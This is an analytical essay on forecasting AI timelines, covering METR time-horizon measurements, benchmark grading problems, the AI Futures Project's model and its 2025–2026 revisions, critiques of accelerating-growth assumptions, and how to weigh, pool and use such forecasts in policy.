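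METR's November update included some work that a computer can't grade. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had found earlier that AI models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when only automatic checks are used.

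In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. The gap matters for timelines because the results of open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction or running an organisation, are slow to appear and hard to score. If the gap keeps growing, progress on verifiable tasks will become a weaker guide to when AI can do open-ended ones. Few measurements of open-ended work exist, so it is hard to tell how fast the gap is growing.

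Naam estimates the gap from data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI doing real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters infer for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These inferred horizons are not METR measurements, and Naam discusses the objection that real work may include requests that nobody could have fulfilled. Even a large error in this comparison would leave a considerable gap. For a forecast, whether the gap is widening matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 would delay a forecast by less than two years, because it equals about five doublings at 131 days each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the delay will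 keep getting longer, though five months is a short time from which to estimate a trend.

Even tasks that a computer can grade may be graded wrongly. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs automatic tests on AI's repairs to real software. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Scores are too high when models remember solutions and too low when tests reject good work. If the tests for one problem in ten rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 90%. The AI Digest respondents, whose forecast for this benchmark was too high, may therefore have overestimated either AI's progress or the accuracy of the benchmark's grading.

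Benchmarks also stop showing progress once the best models solve nearly every task, because their scores bunch together near the top. Test designers respond with harder tasks, as METR did. But the consistency of a series that spans several sets of tasks then depends on the designers' judgement that the new tasks measure the same thing as the old ones.

Companies keep some of the best evidence private. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that the speedup might be a factor of two. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and a list of what it had left out.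 METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust both the data and METR's reading of them.

### When measures disagree about acceleration

People with accurate data can still disagree about whether AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that three had accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2, fit a single straight line. Models get five attempts at these problems and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that accelerated may share a bias, because companies train for the kinds of tasks that most benchmarks contain.

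The same measure can support two accounts of AI progress. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's began to improve about twice as fast only in late 2025. Someone who tracks only the leading model sees two accelerations and may expect a third, whereas tracking each company shows one acceleration apiece, perhaps because the same training method reached them at different times. The second account gives much less reason to think that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

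Pretraining loss bends sharply in 2026, but the Epoch index and a newer index from METR don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports one hypothesis from METR for this difference, that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR published the hypothesis in a research note, which got less review than its reports normally do.

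Measurement corrects some errors of perception. Random assignment and timing showed that the developers had been slower, and fitting a doubling time to data avoids exponential growth bias. But analysts still have to choose which tasks, success rate, starting year and stage of training matter. Two analysts who agree on all of METR's figures can report that the time horizon grows less than fourfold a year if they start in 2019, or seventeenfold if they start in 2024. Neither has misperceived the data, but a reader who sees only one of their charts won't know that the starting year was a choice.

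## From a measured trend to a date for superintelligence

A forecaster can get a date from a trend in time horizons only after deciding how long a horizon is long enough. METR's 80% horizon for the Mythos preview in spring 2026 was 3.1 hours, and no experiment has shown what length would let AI replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes a model that turns such trends into dates and lets visitors to its website change the assumptions. The group's forecasts have moved by years in both directions since April 2025. It usually explained why, so readers can see how much of the movement came from new measurements and how much from changed judgement.

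### Doublings to a year of work

Suppose that AI could replace programmers once it completed projects that take a person a full working year. At 167 working hours a month, that is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed from 3.1 hours is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take 10.9 doublings. The AI Futures Project has used both requirements at different times, and both doubling times in the table. The last two rows show what happens if growth speeds up or slows down.

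| Growth of the time horizon | Wait for one working year | Wait for three working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 37 months | 44 months |
| Doubles every 5.5 months | 51 months | 60 months |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 25 months | 27 months |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% longer than the last | 57 months | 73 months |

Steady doubling gives dates between mid-2029 and spring 2031. These dates count a "year" as the hours someone works in a year. Counting all 8,760 hours instead would add two doublings, or about eight months at the faster pace.

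Small changes in the length of each doubling affect the date more than either choice in the first two rows. The real model lets growth accelerate this way, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the setting for this acceleration can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Past measurements do little to narrow that range.

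The meaning of a three-year horizon is also unclear. METR (2026) asks whether such an AI could take over a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or could do the whole job alone. We can't tell from METR's measurements, because none of its tasks involve interacting with a person.

### How research feeds back into itself

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, not in months. Effective compute is

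E = C × S

where C is the computing power used for training and S is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of that power. The time horizon grows with E, so it doubles sooner on the calendar if E grows faster.

The model has three main milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher would make the human researchers unnecessary too. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over a typical professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

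AI speeds up its own development through a loop:

1. Programmers and coding AIs write the software for experiments.
2. That work and the available computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. Neither fully replaces the other, so faster coding eventually runs into a shortage of chips.
3. Research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. Multiplying taste by the number of experiments gives the research effort, R.
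4. Research effort raises S.
5. A higher S raises E, which improves AI's coding and taste, and the loop starts again.

In step 4, the growth rate of S is proportional to

R / S^β

where β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips stops growing. Extra research effort then has to come mainly from better taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress therefore speeds up if m is larger than β, but if m is smaller, it slows down unless the company gets more chips.

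Eli Lifland and his coauthors didn't know which was true. With the settings Lifland chose in December 2025, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of AI's boost to research faster than the last in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Even then, superintelligence could arrive within a few years, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

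Some of the model's settings have no data behind them at the values that matter most. The December version treated a researcher about three standard deviations above the median as 3.7 times as good at research as the median one. Extending the pattern to an AI nine standard deviations above the median makes it 3.7³, or about 51 times, as good. No human researcher is near that level, so nobody can check the number. The group acknowledges that many of its values are intuitive guesses, and its members also adjust the results by judgement. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, added a year to the model's date for the automated coder, which gave about 2030. Lifland moved his from late 2030 to 2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

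### What moved the dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. That was their most likely date, but not their median. One of their forecasting models, with typical settings, gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. It gave September 2028 if time horizons grew at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

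In December 2025 the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years after January 2027. The authors divided the delay roughly as follows:

- Two years came from reducing the effect of AI on research before it fully automates coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns by mistake, and it also contained a bug.
- One year came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
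- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- One year came from new settings, mostly for time horizons. Slower growth in measured 80% horizons than they had expected accounted for about seven months of it.

So only about an eighth of the delay clearly came from new measurements of AI. The rest came from rethinking how research works, as the authors themselves said.

The April 2026 revision depended more on data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He made that judgement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and no measurement had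 shown that a one-year horizon would be enough. In the simplified sum, Kokotajlo's new doubling time shortens the wait from 60 months to 44, and the lower requirement reduces it to 37. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody could say which horizon was long enough. It gave the most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

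This made the end point clearer but the starting point less certain. Kokotajlo's factor of 2 was a compromise between METR's second trial, which suggested as little as 1.04, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. METR's first trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge this factor. Starting from 1.2 would give a wait of 33 months, and starting from 4 would give 13.

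### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

The November revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

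The published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the factor was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

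METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic is simple if the overall factor is 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

An overall factor of 1.4 would give 1.32 instead. The difference matters because even the most aggressive version of the group's August forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7 by November.

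The forecasters then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later if the simulations also had to match a factor of 1.2 in May, because that implied slower growth. This filtering makes sense, but the result depends on simulations whose settings the forecasters had recently considered very unlikely. They also tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

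Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations share inputs, such as METR's estimate and what Anthropic reported about its own staff and automation, so they don't independently confirm each other. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

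New data prompted this revision, but much of its size came from judgement. The rise in Anthropic's scores was measured, but the 80% is METR's guess, and Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public version. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they thought such errors very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

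Some of METR's other findings support this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. But it also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

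Mowshowitz (2026) reacted less strongly to the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought much of the change in forecasts was overdue, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) says that a document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, already included an estimated speedup of at least 1.5. If he is right, part of the jump in the forecasts came from forecasters noticing earlier evidence late.

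### Can a curve fix the date by itself?

In June 2025 titotal, the pseudonymous physicist who later persuaded the Forecasting Research Institute to correct its panel report, published a long critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*. A central target was the accelerating curve for time horizons, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The waiting times on such a curve add up to a limit. If the first doubling takes four months, the total for infinitely many doublings is

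4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that starts with a horizon of 3.1 hours reaches a working year in 25 months, and one that starts with a horizon of one second gets there in 36. The forecast depends far more on the choice of curve than on measurements of what AI can do.

titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly and that the authors had given little reason for its exact shape. Many curves pass close to the same few measurements and lead to very different dates.

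The main reply is that growth has to accelerate at some point if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace is always finite, so there would always be longer tasks at which people were better. METR calls this a good argument. But the argument is no reason to expect the acceleration to start now, or each doubling to be 10% shorter than the last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that assuming steady growth would move his model's date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Steady growth with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Whether growth accelerates therefore matters much less to the date if recent growth has been that fast and continues.

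Progress since then has been fast, which supports the group's short doubling times more than it supports the curve. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits for the acceleration it found, might have sped up progress only once. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for why the Mythos preview beat the earlier trend. One was that the model was about five times larger, since it cost about five times as much to use. He found this more plausible than the idea that AI had learned general skills that would make its horizon grow ever faster, though a few months of rapid growth fit either explanation.

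### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In a 2024 article, the philosopher David Thorstad made a more general argument against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that its defenders have not adequately supported the growth assumptions it rests on. Growth would have to stay very fast for a long time, but research usually gets harder as it goes on. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth can also run into a bottleneck, because a process can't go much faster than its slowest essential part. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in performance, as in computer chess.

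The AI Futures Model already includes diminishing returns, through β, and a bottleneck in computing power for experiments, so the dispute is about how strong these effects are. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict extraordinary growth. That standard is fair for a claim that superintelligence will certainly follow from automated research, but a forecaster who gives that outcome a 38% probability needs less evidence.

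The acceleration at Anthropic shows that diminishing returns had not cancelled out AI's help by October 2026. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much extra work it probably took. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The calculation has three steps:

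1. Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If software supplied half of past progress and compute growth stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
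3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a factor of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, which is close, though self-reports are weak confirmation. The result also depends heavily on step 2. If software progress runs at 2.5 times its old rate, labour has to increase about sixfold under Cotra's assumption, but 39-fold if labour counts for only a quarter and experiments for three quarters.

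Cotra considers the acceleration a reason to expect much shorter timelines, because AI that speeds up research now may soon speed it up more. But needing ten times the labour to go twice as fast is the kind of diminishing return Thorstad describes. Both can be right if AI labour grows fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

The evidence on bottlenecks is harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding 23 times as fast, while the other work takes as long as before. The week's work then takes 0.52 weeks, so the researcher is only 1.9 times as productive. In July METR (2026) examined an eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. That increase alone doesn't show whether the bottleneck is severe or mild. AI could have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers turning to other work that was holding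 them back, or the speedup could have been much smaller and the extra code more valuable.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's November report found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so Thorstad's supporters can't examine it. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

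The 2026 evidence covers about a year at one company, mostly as measured on well-specified tasks, and none of it comes from research that AI conducts without people. METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. The results are evidence that AI can already speed up AI research, and they make an automated coder within a few years more likely. They don't show how AI's research taste would improve beyond that of the best human researchers, or whether the supply of chips would then limit progress. If AI matched those researchers in 2027 and progress then slowed for lack of computing power, both the group's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher and Thorstad's doubts about the singularity would be correct.

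## How much confidence to keep in an unreliable forecast

A reader who thinks the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues relies too heavily on judgement still needs some probability that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Distrust of forecasts is a poor reason to choose zero, which would be an extremely confident answer. The right probability depends on what the reader would have believed without the forecast and what they distrust about it.

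### Forecasts as evidence

Bayes' rule treats a forecast like a reading from an imperfect instrument. Written with odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of this forecast if the event is coming / chance of this forecast if it is not)

Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an expert predict that it will. If experts are three times as likely to make this prediction when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the expert would have made the prediction either way, perhaps to please investors, it isn't evidence, and the probability should stay at 10% rather than fall.

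If a second, equally good expert reached the same view independently, the probability would rise from 25% to 50%, but it would stay at 25% if the second expert were only repeating the first.

The factor of three is an assumption. To measure it, researchers would need many cases in which AGI did or didn't arrive on time.

### Half-trusting an argument

Forecasts often come with an argument, and a listener may doubt the argument more than the person. Suppose an argument implies an 80% chance of AGI by some date. The listener gives it an even chance of being a good guide, and would otherwise believe 10%. The listener's overall probability is

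0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

A listener who would otherwise believe 30% should end up at 55%. Someone who would otherwise believe 10%, and gives the argument only a one in ten chance of being a good guide, should still end up at 17%.

Distrusting a forecast moves a reader's estimate towards the probability they would hold without it, rather than towards zero, so distrust can raise the estimate as well as lower it. If an argument that AGI is impossible implies a 1% chance of AGI, a reader who half trusts the argument and would otherwise believe 30% should estimate 15.5%.

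This shifts the dispute to the fallback, which is also hard to settle. One option is a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events that have never happened. After n failed attempts, and with no other information, the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is

k / (n + k + 1)

AI research began as a field in 1956. If each year counts as an attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But a year of research in 2026 involves far more people and computing power than a year in the 1960s. If attempts are units of research effort, and the next ten years bring as much effort as all the years so far, the chance is about 50%. Both calculations leave out everything known about current AI systems, and their results differ by a factor of about four. A sceptic who rejects every published timeline and falls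 back on 10% is also making a forecast, and needs to defend the choice of what to count as an attempt.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about whether someone has judged other evidence well. In a 2010 article with that title, David Christensen imagined a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen argued that the doctor should become less confident, although he has learned nothing new about the patient and even if his diagnosis was flawless, because he can't use his reasoning to show that the same reasoning is sound. He has to set it aside and ask what he would believe without it.

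Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and some other philosophers doubt that such evidence must always undo a belief reached by correct reasoning. On their view, if the doctor read the symptoms correctly, the symptoms still support the diagnosis. Philosophers dispute what rationality requires here, but this view doesn't much help AI forecasters, who can't tell by introspection whether their own reasoning was correct. Kahneman, similarly, couldn't tell from his feeling of knowing the officer candidates whether he really knew them.

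Research on expert judgement is higher-order evidence about timelines, because it is about forecasters rather than computers. In the mixture above, it shifts weight from the argument to the fallback, which is whatever the forecaster would believe after setting the argument aside.

A hospital could look up how often exhausted doctors are right, and if the answer were 70%, the doctor could adopt that as his confidence. Nobody has an equivalent figure for thirty-year technology forecasts. The obvious source would be old forecasts whose dates have passed, but Open Philanthropy found many of them too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another, from 1983, was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000.

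Higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a judgment is, can also show which way the judgment is likely to be wrong. A tired doctor who learns that tired colleagues usually miss infections should become more worried about infection, not just less sure of the diagnosis. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, which is a reason to raise the next benchmark forecast. It is a weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AGI, because that date also depends on how much the benchmarks fail to measure.

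### How doubt widens a forecast

Some people accept a forecaster's central date but think the forecaster is too sure of it. They should keep the median and widen the range around it. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Waiting half as long as the median or less is then exactly as likely as waiting twice as long or more. With a median of 20 years, the chance that the event happens within t years is

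Φ(ln(t / 20) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, found in any statistics table, and σ sets the spread. About two thirds of the probability lies between 12 and 33 years if σ is 0.5, and between 6 and 66 years if σ is 1.2.

| Wait | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 0.3% | 12% |
| 10 years or less | 8% | 28% |
| 20 years or less | 50% | 50% |
| 40 years or less | 92% | 72% |
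| More than 80 years | 0.3% | 12% |

The wider forecast makes arrival within five years about 45 times as likely, and it raises the chance of a wait of more than 80 years by the same amount. People who say that nobody knows when AGI will come, and therefore that it won't come soon, are accounting for the higher chance of a long wait but not the higher chance of an early arrival.

The effect reverses when the median is close. With a median of three years, roughly that of some 2026 forecasts, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.2 lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 85% to 66% and raises the chance of a wait of more than 12 years from 0.3% to 12%. Doubt about forecasts was a reason to take early AGI more seriously in 2010, when most medians were decades away, but with the short medians of 2026 it is also a reason to plan for delay.

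### Averaging many forecasts

Averaging forecasts is certain to reduce some errors. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. The average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the average forecast scores 0.16. Either way, the average forecast beats the forecasters' average score by 0.04, though it won't always beat the better of the two forecasters.

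Averaging forecasts does not reduce errors that all the forecasters share. Suppose that each of 100 forecasters typically misses a date by ten years. If their errors are independent, the average typically misses by one year. If half of the variance comes from a common error, the average typically misses by about seven years, and adding another 900 people hardly helps. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. Their agreement strengthens the signal only to the extent that these methods are independent. The people who answer surveys and trade in markets read about the same new AI systems, and often the same models of computing power.

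By far the largest test of pooled forecasts appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Metaculus, Manifold and two real-money betting markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and covered twelve subjects over ten years. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, reports that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall, even early on, when information was still scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) ("Israeli scientists tried to answer the question"), they were already highly calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, they became more accurate mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

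*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) provides good evidence that human judgement about the future has some value for ordinary questions. It provides much weaker support for forecasts of AGI dates, because the study covers only questions that have resolved, over horizons of up to a few years, and so doesn't test thirty-year forecasts. The forecasts were also biased in some subjects. Participants underestimated the chances of events connected with elections and overestimated those connected with war, international relations and technology.

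Taken at face value, the technology bias suggests that pooled AGI dates are too early, while the scored record on AI benchmarks suggests that forecasters underestimate how fast AI progresses. Both can be true, because technology covers much more than AI, and asking whether a company will launch a product by June is quite different from asking what score a model will get on a test. Nobody knows which kind of question an AGI forecast resembles more, so neither bias can be used to correct it.

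The method of pooling forecasts also affects their accuracy. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. For AGI, those records would have to come from other questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's, but not more accurate than extending the trend.

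Market prices are harder to interpret over long periods. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that a market's probability is not the average belief of its traders, and that outsiders can't tell why anyone is buying or selling. Prices for distant dates also depend on what traders could earn elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays one dollar in 2045 if AGI has arrived, and a trader could earn 4% a year on other investments. If the trader thought AGI by 2045 was 60% likely, they would pay at most 28 cents for the contract in 2026, unless the market paid interest. Someone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that traders thought AGI was unlikely by then.

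### AI as a forecaster

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, takes some questions from forecasting sites and bases others on published data series, such as share prices. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting sites, but its margin could easily be due to chance.

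Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and had rarely updated their answers. The institute itself lists the age of the human scores as a caveat. Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

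Metaculus runs a newer comparison, in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This comparison answers the complaint about old human scores, at least for short-range questions. It also shows the limits of averaging, since adding weak forecasters to good ones made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

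A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one's forecasts if the two make different errors. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes an AI system that did worse than the prediction market on a set of market questions. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market's forecasts alone.

These tests give little evidence about how reliable forecasts of AGI are. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in the spring of 2026 were all about events due between January and May. Human superforecasters also lack a track record on long-term questions, and in 2023 *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* called them an imperfect fit for such questions. AI systems might forecast distant events as well as near ones, but nobody will be able to score their long-term forecasts for many years.

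AI forecasters have also misjudged AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one in September. AI forecasters that learn from human writing and consult human prediction markets may well share human errors, and if they do, their agreement with people adds little evidence.

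AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast may not show a government what its actions would cause. Suppose that governments would require licences for AI development only if progress became alarmingly fast. AGI could then arrive sooner in the futures with licences than in those without, even if licensing slowed it down. A forecaster can reduce this problem by holding more of the other circumstances fixed, but that takes many combined forecasts, so it is much easier for an AI than for a panel of people. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a computer strategy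 game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can't do that in the real world, so success in the game would be encouraging but indirect evidence.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of AI-caused extinction to set policy. They argue that the estimates are poorly grounded and that relying on them would be illegitimate, because a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a forecaster's intuition does not provide one. They recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. Their argument is about extinction, but it also applies to AGI dates to the extent that these come from intuition.

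The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that every decision contains an implicit forecast. A simple case shows how. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L when the event happens, it pays for itself on average when

p > C / L

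Suppose an emergency programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within five years. The programme is worth funding if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 5%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not anyone has estimated it. The right decision can depend on the spread of the forecast. Two advisers might both expect AGI in 20 years, but the one with a narrow forecast puts the chance of arrival within five years at 0.3% and advises against the programme, while the one with a wide forecast puts it at 12% and advises in favour.

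The reply is right about decisions like this one, but it proves less than it seems to. Rejecting the programme shows only that the government is acting as if the probability were below 5%, not whether it has thought carefully about that figure. Forecasts of 12% and 60% would both support the programme, so nobody has to settle which is better. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach.

The main conflict is over measures that are expensive, restrict what people may do, and make sense only if the probability is high. If a ban were worthwhile only above 40%, and credible forecasts ran from 10% to 65%, the decision would depend on a number nobody can test. Inaction also implies a probability, but that doesn't make any of the forecasts more reliable. But inaction needs to be justified too, since a government that leaves a dangerous technology alone exposes people to a risk they haven't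 accepted. For such measures, evidence that opponents can inspect should count for more than a panel's percentage.

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan. Planners prepare for the crisis because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing how likely it is. This approach works well for drawing up plans, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each one, because budgets are limited and many disasters are plausible.

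They also recommend deciding in advance which observations would change a policy. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Funding for innovation needn't wait for either signal, and help for workers can follow measured job losses. Waiting for a signal lets people act without agreeing on a date now, but it works only if they can complete the response before the danger arrives.

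Committing to act on a signal also requires someone to see the signal. Companies hold most of the data on how much of their research AI does, so a government that commits to act when AI automates half of AI research might not learn that this has happened until months later.
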